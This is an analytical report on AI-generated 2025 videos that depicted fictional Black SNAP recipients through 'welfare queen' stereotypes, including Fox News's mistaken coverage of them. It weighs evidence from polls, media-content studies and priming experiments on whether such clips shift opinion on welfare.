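# How AI-generated video can use racial stereotypes to change opinion on welfare

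## The SNAP videos of 2025 and the question they raise

AI-generated videos about food stamps spread across American social media in October 2025, while a federal government shutdown was threatening to stop the benefit. Most showed fictional Black women arguing with shop staff over their benefits, stealing groceries or boasting about living on public money. *Fake AI-Generated Videos Perpetuate Stereotypes About SNAP Recipients*, a bulletin from the US health policy research organisation KFF, describes several that collected millions of views within days. Fox News reported some of the clips as real. The women in them are a new version of the "welfare queen", the stereotype of a recipient living well at taxpayers' expense that Ronald Reagan popularised in the 1970s.

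Some press coverage suggested that the clips were turning viewers against welfare, meaning public assistance reserved for people with low incomes. That may be true, but a viewer who already thought recipients were cheats could leave a furious comment on a clip without having changed their opinion. The questions are whether such clips change opinion at all and, if so, whether they do it by drawing on racial beliefs that viewers already hold.

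### The programme and its recipients

SNAP, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, is the federal food benefit that many Americans still call food stamps. Recipients get it on an Electronic Benefits Transfer (EBT) card, which they can use to buy most groceries but not alcohol, hot food or household goods. A household generally qualifies if its gross income is no more than 130 percent of the federal poverty level and its income after deductions is no more than 100 percent. For a family of four, those limits were $3,483 and $2,680 a month in late 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *What the data says about food stamps in the U.S.* (2023, updated November 2025). Households with a member who is disabled or aged 60 or over need to meet only the limit on income after deductions. Most other working-age adults also have to meet work rules, which Congress tightened in July 2025.

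A household's SNAP benefit is the maximum for its size minus 30 percent of its net income, because the rules assume the household can spend that share on food. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which runs the programme, reports in *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2026) that about 42.1 million people received benefits in fiscal year 2025, and that these averaged $187.91 per person and $352.80 per household each month.

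The "42 million" in most coverage of the clips is therefore a 2025 figure and is now well out of date. Henderson's *SNAP Enrollment Drops 5.6 Million as Work Rules Take Hold* (2026) gives 35.8 million recipients for August 2026, down from 41.4 million a year earlier. PBS News' *Enrollment in SNAP grocery aid is dropping faster than expected* (2026) links the decline to the July 2025 law, which Congress passed before most of the clips existed, so the decline should not be attributed to the videos.

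Actual SNAP recipients are mostly unlike the people in the clips. Ward and Monkovic (2026) analysed the department's case records for fiscal year 2024 in *Characteristics of Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Households*. Children made up 39 percent of recipients, and people aged 60 or over made up another 20 percent. About a fifth of SNAP households consisted of a single adult living with children, the kind of household most of the clips imply. These households received $569 a month on average.

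News reports contradicted each other on the race of SNAP recipients. HuffPost's *This Racist SNAP Video Is Everywhere Online* reported that most are white, and Axios' *Racist AI fakes are now a business* made the stronger claim that most are non-Hispanic white. Black Enterprise's *Internet Enraged Over Racist AI Videos Depicting Black Women* put the white share at 37 percent. Much of the confusion comes from differences in how sources count Hispanic people, who can be of any race.

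| Group | USDA case records, fiscal 2024 (Ward and Monkovic) | Census Bureau survey, 2023 (Pew Research Center) |
|---|---|---|
| White, not Hispanic | 35.5% | 37.4% |
| White, including Hispanic | not given | 61.1% |
| Black | 24.7% (not Hispanic) | 28.7% |
| Hispanic, any race | 16.5% | 30.0% |
| Race unknown | 16.6% | none listed |

Non-Hispanic white people are the largest group of recipients but not a majority. "Most recipients are white" is true only if white Hispanics count as white, and the claim in Axios is wrong on either set of data. HuffPost cited white shares of 44.6 percent among adults and 31.5 percent among children in 2020, which do not support its claim either.

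The Census Bureau's survey, which has no unknown-race group, finds that 37.4 percent of SNAP recipients are non-Hispanic white. The department's records list race as unknown for 16.6 percent of recipients, and nearly nine in ten of those people would have to be non-Hispanic white for the program to have a white majority. About a quarter of recipients are Black, so an audience that learned about SNAP from the clips alone would get a badly distorted picture of who uses it.

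The clips also appeared while the programme was in trouble. The shutdown began on 1 October 2025 and lasted 43 days. October's benefits went out in full, but late that month the department announced that "the well has run dry" and that it would issue none on 1 November, CBS News reported. On 31 October two federal judges ruled that the administration had to use contingency money to pay at least part of the benefit. Weeks of confusion followed. Fischler's *The shutdown tug-of-war over SNAP benefits* describes a letter of 8 November asking states to "undo" that month's payments, and a judge's order against it two days later. Millions of people had reason to post about SNAP, so an AI-generated video of an angry recipient fitted easily among the genuine ones.

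### From the July clips to the Fox News story

Videos like these predate the shutdown. Black Enterprise traced one clip to July 2025, when a TikTok account posted it with a tag for Veo 3, Google's video generator. In the clip, a Black woman in a hair bonnet shouts at a clerk in a government office because she cannot use her EBT card to buy her six children Happy Meals. Later she tells a friend that she will eat out while the children have watermelon at home. The caption invited viewers to follow a link and make a video like it. Users recirculated the clip in October, when the news made it newly relevant.

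By then the tools had become easier to use. OpenAI released its Sora app on 30 September, and NPR's *Kiss reality goodbye* (2025) describes a feed of only generated videos, each about ten seconds long, with a text box where any user could request another. Generated video was only part of what people were seeing. Tuquero (2025), in *Who gets food stamps?*, examined a misleading chart that appeared to show that most recipients were non-white and foreign; one X post of the chart had 3.1 million views by 27 October. Miller (2025), for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, examined a clip on a similar theme that people had staged and filmed.

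The best-known Sora clip appeared on TikTok on 28 October. The 15-second video imitates a street interview by Fox 5 Atlanta, a local television station. A woman tells the reporter that she gets over $2,500 a month in food stamps and sells $2,000 worth of them for $1,200 to $1,500 in cash. In *Video of Atlanta Lady Saying She Sells Her $2,000 In SNAP*, Duke (2025) traced the clip to an account that disclosed the use of AI with an "#AI" tag in the caption and an AI label on the post. Other users then copied the video to other platforms without the label.

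The sums in the clip should have shown that it was fake, since Miller puts the maximum benefit for a family of seven at $1,571 a month. A TikTok post of the clip, since deleted, still drew nearly 500,000 views, according to AfroTech. An influencer with more than 427,000 followers on X called what she saw "an absolute SCAM".

Three days later, on the afternoon of 31 October, the Fox News website ran a story based on different videos under the headline "SNAP Beneficiaries Threaten to Ransack Stores Over Government Shutdown". TheWrap's *Fox News Digital Falls for AI Videos of Fake SNAP Beneficiaries’ Complaints* reconstructed the original from an archived copy. The story mistakenly presented AI-generated TikTok clips as testimony from real recipients, including one of a woman complaining about "seven different baby daddies" and another of a woman saying that taxpayers had a duty to feed her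 children. It also cited a Fox contributor who had called one of the videos "insane". Blavity noted that social media users had been pointing out for days that such videos were fake.

Fox then rewrote the article under the same date, changing the headline to "AI Videos of SNAP Beneficiaries Complaining About Cuts Go Viral" and removing the contributor's remarks. In an editor's note at the bottom, Fox acknowledged that the earlier version had covered videos that "appear to have been generated by AI without noting that". Some weeks later the page was gone from the site, according to The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025), a reprint of New York Times reporting.

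By early November, Fox had corrected its story, which had treated AI-generated women as real, but the correction seems to have contained another error. HuffPost found that one woman in the story was real. She had been joking about taxpayers' responsibility for her child, and someone had edited the video so that the joke was lost. Wilkins's *Fox News Falls for AI-Generated Footage of Poor People* reports that the rewritten story described the clip with that line as apparently AI-generated, though the article's publisher later corrected its own references to which videos were generated.

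### Hostile comments as evidence

Many viewers reacted with open hostility to SNAP. HuffPost reported that "Free ride is over" was among the top comments on a TikTok clip of a Black woman whose card fails. Under a YouTube clip of a woman claiming to sell her benefits, someone wrote that this was why the government was taking SNAP away. Axios wrote that the videos had "seemingly influenced" commenters to turn against the whole programme. In the most systematic look at the reaction, published in The Star, the Times used AI tools to help classify comments from more than 3,000 users on the benefit-selling clip and found that nearly two-thirds responded as if the interview were real.

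That is decent evidence that the clip fooled people, but much weaker evidence that it changed their views on SNAP, mainly because nobody knows what the commenters thought before they saw it. Someone who writes "free ride is over" may have wanted the programme cut for years.

Commenters are also an unrepresentative sample of viewers. Three thousand people equal less than one percent of the clip's half a million views, and they are the ones it moved enough to comment. Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks AI videos, told HuffPost that the makers of "rage bait" design it to provoke that response. Some of the accounts may also have been inauthentic; the Times could not establish what part such accounts played in these conversations.

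One case in the Axios article suggests that the clips can work without deceiving people. A user identified a video as fake and still urged others to share it, because it justified what the user already believed about SNAP fraud. Tom Mould, a folklore scholar who has interviewed SNAP recipients about welfare stories, described the same habit to HuffPost, saying that people seize on a story that feeds an existing animosity and pass it on as proof that they were right.

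The clips could still do harm by strengthening opinions people already hold. Michael Huggins of the racial justice group Color of Change told Axios that an image affects people even when they know it is false. He may be right, but the comments can't show whether he is.

### Four ways a clip could work

"The clip changed opinion" can mean several different things, and each calls for different evidence. It helps to write a viewer's support for SNAP as a rough sum:

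support = baseline − *b* × (negative racial attitude) − *c* × (believed fraud) + *d* × (perceived deservingness) + *e* × (perceived support among others)

The letters are weights that show how much each consideration counts in the final judgement. The sum distinguishes the four routes, though nobody's mind literally works like this.

**Racial priming** raises *b*. The viewer's racial attitude doesn't change, but it has more influence on what they think about SNAP. Suppose support runs from 0 to 100, and racial attitudes run from −1 (most favourable to Black Americans) to +1 (most hostile). Without the clip, support is 60 − 10 × attitude; with it, 60 − 20 × attitude. The most hostile viewer drops from 50 to 40, while the most favourable one rises from 70 to 80. If the audience is evenly balanced, average support does not change. A study that measured only the average would miss the priming,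 so researchers check whether the gap between hostile and favourable viewers has widened.

Priming depends on an association that viewers already hold, and an episode in Arkansas suggests that this one comes to mind very easily for some people. *Arkansas campaign ad sparks conservative backlash* (Turbay and Tang, 2026) describes a video in which the state's governor promoted work rules for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The video showed the idle recipient as a young white man called Brad, and several conservative commentators demanded to know why he was not a Black woman. Ange-Marie Hancock, who wrote a book on the "welfare queen", called such tropes "chronically accessible". Her comment is a scholar's interpretation of how a few commentators reacted, not a measurement of public opinion. If the stereotype is always so accessible, a clip may trigger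 it easily but perhaps add less to what viewers already think.

**Belief change** alters what the viewer takes to be true, such as how common fraud is or who receives benefits. KFF was describing this when it warned that AI can supply old myths with new visual "evidence". According to a 2018 Congressional Research Service report cited by HuffPost, investigators established fraud by a recipient in about 14 of every 10,000 SNAP households. That figure counts only the cases officials caught, so the true rate is presumably higher, but it would have to be far higher to match the impression the clips give.

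**A lower judgement of deservingness** means that viewers are less inclined to think recipients need help through no fault of their own and are entitled to it. Viewers can make this judgement without believing that recipients commit fraud. The woman in the July clip breaks no rule by having six children, and a viewer could accept that she is eligible and still resent paying for her. Much of the detail in these videos (the several fathers, the neglected children, the demands on taxpayers) is about her character and has little to do with whether she is cheating.

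The last route is **a changed sense of what others think**. People may adjust their views, or voice them more readily, when they believe that most others agree. The script of the benefit-selling clip suggests such agreement when the woman explains "why everybody's upset" and the reporter replies that "that's the frustration we're hearing out here in downtown Atlanta". Thousands of angry comments and a headline on a national news site can give the same impression, even to people who know that the woman is not real.

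In practice the routes overlap. A viewer who comes to think fraud is common will probably also judge recipients less deserving. The main route still matters, because exposing a clip as fake should undo much of the damage if the clip works mainly by changing beliefs, but might do very little if it works mainly through one of the other three routes.

### Separating an effect from prior agreement

The obvious study would compare people who saw the clips with people who did not. It would almost certainly mislead, because viewers do not end up in front of these videos by chance. They follow certain accounts, they have friends who share certain things, and recommendation systems respond to what they have watched before. The gap between the two groups therefore has two parts:

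observed gap = effect of the clip on those who saw it + gap that would have existed anyway

Suppose 60 percent of people who saw a clip want SNAP cut, compared with 45 percent of those who did not. If 57 percent of the first group would have wanted cuts anyway, the clip accounts for 3 of the 15 points and prior agreement for the other 12. A survey taken only afterwards cannot measure that 57 percent. Surveying the same people before and after helps, but it would not isolate the clip's effect here, because the shutdown, the court rulings and the arguments over them were shifting opinion during the same weeks.

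Random assignment solves the problem. If a researcher flips a coin to decide what each participant sees, the two groups will be alike on average in their politics, racial attitudes and everything else, including things nobody measured. The second part of the gap is then zero apart from luck, and statisticians can calculate how large a gap luck alone would tend to produce.

The effect that the experiment measures depends on what the comparison group watches. Comparing a welfare clip with an unrelated video measures the effect of the clip as a whole. Comparing two versions with the same script, one spoken by a Black woman and the other by a white woman, isolates the effect of the speaker's race. Showing the same clip with and without an AI label helps test whether believing the clip is real matters. To test for priming, the researcher also has to measure racial attitudes, preferably before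 participants watch the clip, so that it can't affect their answers.

No published experiment appears to have done any of this with AI-generated welfare clips and then asked viewers about policy. The evidence therefore has to come from studies of campaign advertisements, photographs of welfare recipients, written descriptions, and AI-generated videos on other subjects, which makes conclusions about the welfare clips less certain.

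These studies report their results in two units that are easy to confuse. One is the percentage point, which is the difference between two percentages. If support for SNAP falls from 50 percent to 45 percent, it has fallen by 5 percentage points, which is 10 percent of its starting level. Researchers use percentage points when the outcome is a yes or a no.

When people answer on a scale, such as 1 to 7, researchers often divide the difference between the groups' averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. If the standard deviation is 1.5 and the clip lowers the average by 0.3, the effect is 0.2 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of this size would move a person from the middle of the untreated group to a position below about 58 percent of it.

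Percentage points can be roughly converted into standard deviations. For a yes-or-no question, the standard deviation is the square root of *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the share answering yes. If half of people answer yes, the standard deviation is 0.5, so a shift of 5 percentage points equals 0.1 standard deviations. If one person in ten answers yes, the standard deviation is 0.3, and the same shift equals about 0.17 standard deviations.

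## How Americans came to associate welfare with Black recipients

The "welfare queen" stereotype is about fifty years older than the SNAP clips, and the association between welfare and Black Americans is even older. In the early 1960s, *Reader's Digest* and *Look* ran sensational stories about mothers cheating the welfare system, although most known offenders were men. News pictures of poor people still mostly showed white people then, according to Harwood's review of a later book on the subject by the political scientist Martin Gilens.

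Newsmagazines then began to show Black people more often in pictures of the poor. Gilens (1996), in *Race and Poverty in America*, found that Black people had made up an average of 54 percent of the poor people pictured in three leading newsmagazines since 1965. By 1973, about three-quarters of magazine pictures of welfare recipients showed Black people, who were 35 percent of recipients. Politicians and officials were also discussing poverty in more racial terms. In a 1965 government report, for example, Daniel Patrick Moynihan blamed Black poverty largely on the breakdown of the Black family.

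The term "welfare queen" came later, in 1974, when the *Chicago Tribune* and *Jet* magazine covered the case of Linda Taylor. Prosecutors eventually charged Taylor with $8,000 of fraud under four aliases, and in 1977 a court convicted her of illegally obtaining 23 welfare cheques under two of them.

In a speech in Asheville, North Carolina, in January 1976, while seeking the Republican presidential nomination, Reagan described a woman with 80 names, 30 addresses and 12 Social Security cards, and said her tax-free cash income was more than $150,000. Taylor may well have stolen more than prosecutors could prove, but the charges against her involved far less than that. Reagan never gave the woman's name or race. If his listeners had been seeing the same magazines as other Americans, many of them probably assumed she was Black.

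The stereotype also influenced policy. In the 1990s, partly because of it, 22 states stopped raising payments to mothers who had another child while on welfare. In 1996 Congress replaced Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), the main cash benefit for poor families, with a programme that had work requirements and a five-year limit.

Most people answering the older surveys probably took "welfare" to mean AFDC, which is a separate programme from SNAP. Carpenter, Debnam Guzman and colleagues, who ran an experiment on mistaken beliefs about recipients, list six programmes that researchers have called welfare, including SNAP, Medicaid and housing assistance. Because the term has been used so differently, findings about "welfare" apply only roughly to food benefits.

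### What Gilens counted

Gilens collected all 182 stories on poverty that *Time*, *Newsweek* and *U.S. News & World Report* published from 1988 to 1992. Their pictures showed 635 poor people, and coders could determine the race of 560. A second coder checked a quarter of the pictures and almost always agreed. The coders also used captions and text to record each person's age and, for working-age adults, whether they had a job. Gilens then compared the results with census figures.

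| | Actual poor people | Poor people pictured in newsmagazines |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 29% | 62% |
| Aged 65 or over | 11% | 2% |
| Working-age adults with a job | 51% | 15% |
| Working-age Black adults with a job | 42% | 12% |
| Other working-age adults with a job | 54% | 27% |

Television coverage was similar. In a random sample of 50 network news stories about poverty, 65.2 percent of the poor people whose race coders could identify were Black.

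Later writers often misreport these figures. For example, Nieman Reports' *Media's Role in Changing the Face of Poverty* states that Black people appeared in 62 percent of newsmagazine stories and 65 percent of television stories. Gilens's figures are the percentages of poor people shown who were Black, in stories about poverty in general. In magazine stories about public welfare, 57 percent of the poor people pictured were Black. The distortion in those stories was also smaller than the table suggests, because Black Americans made up a larger share of welfare recipients than of the poor.

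The magazines' pictures exaggerated the share of poor people who were Black, but they also linked Black poverty with idleness, which may matter more. They showed few poor people of any race with jobs, and hardly any poor Black people with jobs. "Underclass" was a loose term for people in long-term poverty, whom many Americans associated with crime and welfare dependency. Stories about the underclass pictured 36 people whose race could be identified, and all of them were Black. The magazines also almost never showed elderly poor people, the group that Americans are most willing to help.

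It is harder to show that the pictures shaped what people believed. Gilens looked for periods when the pictures and public beliefs had both changed, and found two. Between 1985 and 1991, survey respondents' median guess of the share of poor Americans who were Black rose from 39 to 50 percent, while the Black share of poor people pictured in the magazines rose from 50 to 63 percent. Between 1982 and 1994, the proportion of people saying that most poor Americans were Black fell from 63 to 55 percent, while the magazine share fell from 34 to 26 percent. Pictures and beliefs moved in the same direction both times, but this would happen by chance one time in four, and Gilens did not treat it as proof.

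His better argument compares answers from different states. In Idaho, Montana, Wyoming, Utah and the Dakotas, Black people were 1 percent of the poor, yet respondents there estimated the national share at 47 percent. In Michigan and Pennsylvania, where the local share was 31 percent, respondents estimated 50 percent. People who lived among very different poor populations gave almost the same national estimate, so they can't have been basing it mainly on their neighbours. The news is a likely source, along with entertainment, politicians and other people's conversation.

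### Beliefs about work

In his 1999 book *Why Americans Hate Welfare*, Gilens argued that white opponents of welfare think the money goes to undeserving Black people who would rather live off the government than work. On this account, opposition depends on beliefs about both who receives welfare and how hard those people try, so misjudging how many poor people are Black would not by itself turn anyone against welfare.

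Both beliefs were common. In 1990 the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running national survey, asked people to rate Black Americans on a seven-point scale from "lazy" to "hard working". Forty-seven percent of white respondents chose a point on the lazy side and 17 percent a point on the hard-working side. (The figure would mean more next to the same people's ratings of white Americans.)

In a 1985 *Los Angeles Times* poll that Gilens analysed, 46 percent of white respondents who thought that most poor people were Black wanted to cut welfare spending, compared with 26 percent of those who thought that less than a quarter were. Gilens also used regression to estimate how strongly white respondents' beliefs about the Black share of the poor predicted their opposition to welfare. An estimate one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.19 standard deviations more opposition, or 0.18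 when holding age, sex, income, ideology and party constant.

This relationship is real but modest. A value of 0.19, when squared, means that the estimates alone can account for less than 4 percent of the variation in opposition. The 20-point gap in the poll therefore does not show that racial misperception explains most opposition to welfare. Beliefs about how hard Black people work may well predict opposition better, since they are closer to a judgement about who deserves help.

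### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

The best-known evidence that the word "welfare" has associations beyond aid to the poor comes from a wording experiment in the General Social Survey (GSS). Interviewers ask whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various things. Since 1984, they have asked some respondents about "welfare" and others, chosen at random, about "assistance to the poor". *Trends in National Spending Priorities, 1973-2018* (Smith and Son, 2019) reports the answers.

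| Spending on | Too little, 1994 | Too much, 1994 | Too little, 2018 | Too much, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 13.1% | 62.4% | 23.6% | 38.9% |
| Assistance to the poor | 59.3% | 15.5% | 73.2% | 7.2% |
| Assistance to Blacks | 26.5% | 29.4% | 48.5% | 13.0% |

In 2018, the change in wording shifted the share of respondents who answered "too little" by almost 50 percentage points. Respondents heard one version or the other at random, so the wording must have caused the difference.

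Race is one explanation for why Americans respond differently to "welfare" and "assistance to the poor". Another is that "assistance to the poor" describes an aim, while "welfare" brings to mind particular programmes that people may think are badly run. Smith and Son favour the second explanation and write that many Americans consider welfare a failed programme.

The third row of the table shows that "assistance to Blacks" was more popular than "welfare" in every survey from 1984 to 2018 that included both. This is hard to explain if people dislike welfare only because they think of it as help for Black Americans, though some respondents may have softened their answers when the question named a racial group. The result is still consistent with Gilens's argument, which concerns Black people whom respondents imagine as unwilling to work, because "assistance to Blacks" could suggest schools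 or job training. The wording gap reflects everything that people dislike about "welfare", so nobody can tell from it alone how much of that dislike is racial.

In this series, the proportion saying that the country spent too much on welfare jumped from 45.4 percent in 1975 to 63.2 percent in 1976. Reagan's campaign speech may have contributed to the jump, but many other things were also reducing support for welfare spending. The proportion saying that the country spent too much on solving the problems of big cities rose from 14 to 22 percent in the same year, and support for public spending in general was near its lowest point.

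### Recent polls

The same sensitivity to wording makes polls from around the time of the clips hard to interpret. In June 2025, before the earliest of the clips described above, AP-NORC's *Few want spending reductions on federal benefit programs* (2025) reported that roughly half of adults thought the government spent too little on food and nutrition programmes like SNAP, while less than a quarter thought it spent too much. Among Republicans, 46 percent said too much and 18 percent too little. In a September poll, AP-NORC (2025) found that 54 percent of adults thought the government spent too little on helping people in need, while 22 percent said too much.

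In mid-November, two weeks after the Fox News story, Napolitan News Service (2025) published a poll with a very different result. Forty percent of voters said the government spent too much on SNAP, and only 19 percent said too little.

The June and November figures differ sharply, but the difference is almost no evidence that the clips turned the public against SNAP. AP-NORC interviewed a sample of all adults, while Napolitan surveyed registered voters. The November report puts SNAP spending at about $100 billion a year, and if the question included that sum, it could easily have pushed answers towards "too much". The shutdown had also kept SNAP in the headlines for weeks. To find out whether opinion had moved at all, pollsters would have to ask comparable samples the same question before and after the clips appeared.

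Public attitudes appear milder when survey questions name a race. In June 2024, YouGov's *Government Welfare* (2024) asked whether various groups received too much or too little government help, randomly calling it "welfare" or "assistance". With both wordings combined, 20 percent said Black Americans got too much and 19 percent said the same of white Americans. Thirty-six percent said Black Americans got too little, compared with 23 percent for white Americans.

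Some Americans still hold the old beliefs. Boaz, Fisher and colleagues surveyed 1,280 Americans in April 2024 for *How Race, Religion, and Democratic Values Shape Attitudes Toward Government Assistance* and found that 55 percent of white evangelicals thought most recipients of government assistance were Black. Respondents as a whole did not agree on which group received the most, so the results don't support the paper's conclusion that most people see Black Americans as the main recipients. Two-thirds of respondents also thought that recipients were actively looking for work, which would be surprising if most of the public pictured the "welfare queen". The stereotype seems to be widely known but less widely believed, at least when pollsters ask directly.

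### The racial resentment scale

Since few people admit to prejudice in an interview, political scientists often measure racial attitudes indirectly. The most common tool is the racial resentment scale, which Donald Kinder and Lynn Sanders developed in the 1980s for the American National Election Studies, a series of academic surveys of voters. Respondents rate how strongly they agree or disagree with four statements.

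| Statement, in paraphrase | Answer that counts as resentful |
|---|---|
| Irish, Italian and Jewish Americans overcame prejudice by their own efforts, and Black Americans should too, without special favours | Agree |
| If Black Americans tried harder, they could do as well as white Americans | Agree |
| Slavery and discrimination have made it hard for Black Americans to escape the lower class | Disagree |
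| In recent years Black Americans have got less than they deserve | Disagree |

Researchers usually score each answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most resentful. They average the four scores and often rescale the average to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4. Someone who scores 5, 4, 3 and 4 has an average of 4 and a rescaled score of 0.75.

Critics object that a person can score high without disliking Black people. Someone who thinks that nobody should get special favours from the government will agree with the first statement, and will probably oppose welfare too. The scale would then predict opposition to welfare partly because it measures conservatism. A longer version includes a statement that most Black welfare recipients could manage without the money if they tried, so using that version to explain attitudes to welfare is partly circular.

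Two studies support the critics. In a 1997 experiment, Paul Sniderman and Edward Carmines changed a statement about special favours to refer to new immigrants instead of Black Americans, and opposition stayed the same among both white and Black respondents. Kyle Peyton and Gregory Huber (2021) had people bargain over money. Openly expressed prejudice predicted which white participants discriminated against Black ones, but racial resentment did not.

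The survey by Boaz and colleagues gives another reason to consider the statements separately. Sixty-three percent of respondents agreed that Black Americans should work their way up as other groups had, but only 40 percent agreed that they should try harder. So at least 23 percent agreed with the first statement but not the second, which is much closer to the old stereotype.

Defenders of the scale can reasonably answer part of this criticism by pointing to Kinder and Sanders's definition of resentment as a combination of feelings about Black people and belief in values such as hard work. Kinder and Sanders thought modern prejudice mostly takes the form of a complaint that Black Americans violate those values, so a measure that left out effort would miss it. The immigrant experiment isn't decisive, because a person hostile to several minority groups would also give the same answer about each.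 Researchers can hold ideology constant and check whether the scale still predicts anything, although that works only as well as their measure of ideology.

A high score shows that someone blames Black disadvantage on a lack of effort. The critics are right that it can't show how much of that view comes from racial hostility and how much from general beliefs about effort and government. Direct questions about whether Black people are lazy are less ambiguous, but more people will hide their real answer.

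### The face experiments

Surveys can also miss what comes to mind when nobody has mentioned race. In *The Relationship Between Mental Representations of Welfare Recipients and Attitudes Toward Welfare*, Jazmin Brown-Iannuzzi, Ron Dotsch, Erin Cooley and Keith Payne tried to capture this with pictures. The Association for Psychological Science describes the procedure in *Image of ‘Typical’ Welfare Recipient Linked With Racial Stereotypes*.

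The researchers blended photographs of a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman into a single face. They then laid different patterns of visual noise, similar to television static, over it to make 800 slightly different faces. Participants saw these faces in 400 pairs. The instructions, which did not mention race, asked them to choose the face in each pair that better matched their idea of someone on welfare.

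Next the researchers averaged the faces that participants had picked. Every picture is the same base face plus a noise pattern, so the average is the base face plus the average of the chosen patterns. If someone picks at random, averaging 400 patterns shrinks the noise to about a twentieth, and the result looks much like the base. If they keep picking faces that look darker or less friendly, those features remain in the average. The researchers made a second picture, of a "non-recipient", in the same way.

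More than 400 new participants rated the two pictures without knowing where they came from. They judged the recipient face more African American, lazier, less competent, more hostile and less human. In a final study, the researchers told 229 people that the pictures were composites of real welfare applicants, some of whom had turned out to be responsible and others irresponsible. These participants were less willing to give food stamps or cash assistance to the person in the recipient picture.

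This is good evidence that race is part of the shared image of a welfare recipient, and it is the closest this literature comes to showing what image a SNAP clip might evoke. Raters found one averaged face more African American than another. That could happen if nearly everyone pictured a Black recipient, or if a sizeable minority did and the rest had no racial image. Brown-Iannuzzi and Payne's claim in the Association for Psychological Science release that Americans "overwhelmingly imagine a Black person" therefore goes further than this result supports.

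Cone and colleagues (2020), in *Type I Error Is Inflated in the Two-Phase Reverse Correlation Procedure*, argue that having one group produce the faces and another rate them leads to too many false positives. Even when hundreds of people rate an averaged face, it is still a single face, and adding raters doesn't show how much the people whose choices produced it differed from one another. *Racial Assumptions Color the Mental Representation of Social Class* used a similar two-phase method to study people's images of social classes, so its agreement on the role of race is weaker evidence than agreement from a study using a different method would be.

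A separate weakness of the last study is that the recipient face also looked less happy, less attractive and less likeable than the non-recipient face. People may have refused benefits to the person pictured because they saw a Black person, because they saw someone unpleasant, or because they blended the two impressions.

### What the correlations leave open

Most of the other evidence linking racial attitudes to views on welfare is correlational. Gilens acknowledged that the influence could run the other way, with people who oppose welfare for other reasons, such as its cost, coming to picture the poor as Black. He thought this unlikely because he saw no reason why a view about spending would produce a mistaken belief about the race of poor people. One possible reason is that people who already dislike welfare seek out news and commentary that matches their view and pick up its images of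 the poor.

The more serious worry is that a third belief could lead people both to blame Black disadvantage on a lack of effort and to oppose welfare. In one survey that Gilens cites, 70 percent of respondents believed that anybody in America who works hard can get ahead. People who believe this are likely to blame poor people for being poor, and likely to hold the other two opinions even if neither affects the other. Gilens controlled for party and ideology, which capture some of this belief but surely not all of it.

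White Americans who think of white people as poor are more supportive of welfare and more likely to see recipients as hard-working, according to a summary from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Teaching people that many poor Americans are white might therefore raise support for welfare, or the people who already know this may have been more sympathetic to begin with.

Even a correlation that reflected cause and effect would describe attitudes that people have built up over decades, not what a 15-second clip adds. Measuring the effect of a clip requires controlling what viewers see. In an early television experiment that Gilens describes, Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder randomly varied whether a news story about unemployment featured a white or a Black jobless person. Among white viewers, 71 percent of those who saw the white person afterwards named unemployment as one of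 the country's three most important problems, compared with 53 percent of those who saw the Black person.

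## How racial priming works

In Iyengar and Kinder's television experiment, the white viewers most likely to stress unemployment after seeing a white jobless person were those hostile to Black people, as the political scientist Tali Mendelberg (1997) notes in *Executing Hortons*. Racial priming is a theory about such differences among viewers.

### Mendelberg's theory

Mendelberg's *The Race Card* (2001) sets out the best-known version of the theory, which starts from a contradiction in white public opinion. Nearly all white Americans sincerely accept the principle of racial equality, and they don't want to look racist or think of themselves as racist. Yet many of them also resent Black Americans' claims on public money and hold stereotypes about how hard Black people work.

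The next premise is that a person's answer to a question about food stamps depends partly on what comes to mind, because nobody reviews everything they believe before answering. A racial cue makes racial attitudes easier to recall, which gives them more influence on the answer. This can happen without the person noticing. Mendelberg expects political messages to often activate racial attitudes but rarely change them.

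Racial priming should stop working when a viewer notices that a message disparages Black people. The viewer will see that it breaks the norm of equality, reject it and become more careful about their own reaction. Some people censor themselves out of principle and others because they fear disapproval.

If this theory is right, an implicit appeal should prime racial attitudes more strongly than an explicit one with the same content. Telling people that the message is about race should then be an unusually easy remedy.

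Mendelberg's main example is the 1988 presidential election. Willie Horton, a Black man serving a life sentence for murder in Massachusetts, had escaped during a weekend release and attacked a white couple in their home, raping the woman. George H. W. Bush's campaign used the case against his opponent Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts. The campaign never mentioned Horton's race, but news programmes kept showing his photograph. For 19 of the campaign's 22 weeks, hardly anyone described the story as racial. On 21 October, the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson accused Bush's campaign of playing on white people's racial fears, and Bush's ratings began to fall.

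The timing fits the theory, but ratings change for many reasons in the last weeks of a campaign, and Bush still won. An experiment can separate the effect of the cue from those other influences.

### The priming effect as a formula

Researchers usually test for priming with an equation of this form (its letters have different meanings from those in the earlier sum of four routes):

support = *a* + *b* × cue + *c* × resentment + *d* × (cue × resentment)

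The cue is coded 1 for people who saw it and 0 for people who did not, and resentment runs from 0 to 1. Among people who did not see the cue, *a* is the support of the least resentful, and *c* is the gap in support between the most and least resentful. The cue's effect on the least resentful people is *b*, which is easy to mistake for its average effect. The priming effect, *d*, is how much the cue changes the gap.

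In an invented example, support for SNAP on a scale from 0 to 100 is 60 − 20R without the cue and 70 − 40R with it, where R is resentment. Here *b* is 10 and *d* is −20.

| Resentment (R) | Support without the cue | Support with the cue | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56 | 62 | +6 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 44 | 38 | −6 |

The gap between the people at 0.2 and 0.8 doubles, from 12 points to 24. Each person's support changes by 10 − 20R points, so average support changes by 10 minus 20 times the audience's average resentment. If average resentment is 0.5, the cue divides opinion but leaves average support unchanged. If it is 0.6, average support falls by 2 points, and if it is 0.4, average support rises by 2. The same clip could therefore lower support for SNAP among one set of followers and raise it among another.

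The priming effect is hard to measure because it is the difference between the cue's effects on two groups, participants who are resentful and those who are not. If the groups are the same size and half of each sees the cue, this difference has twice the standard error of the cue's average effect, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as many people. Many priming experiments were small, which is a reason to distrust their exact numbers.

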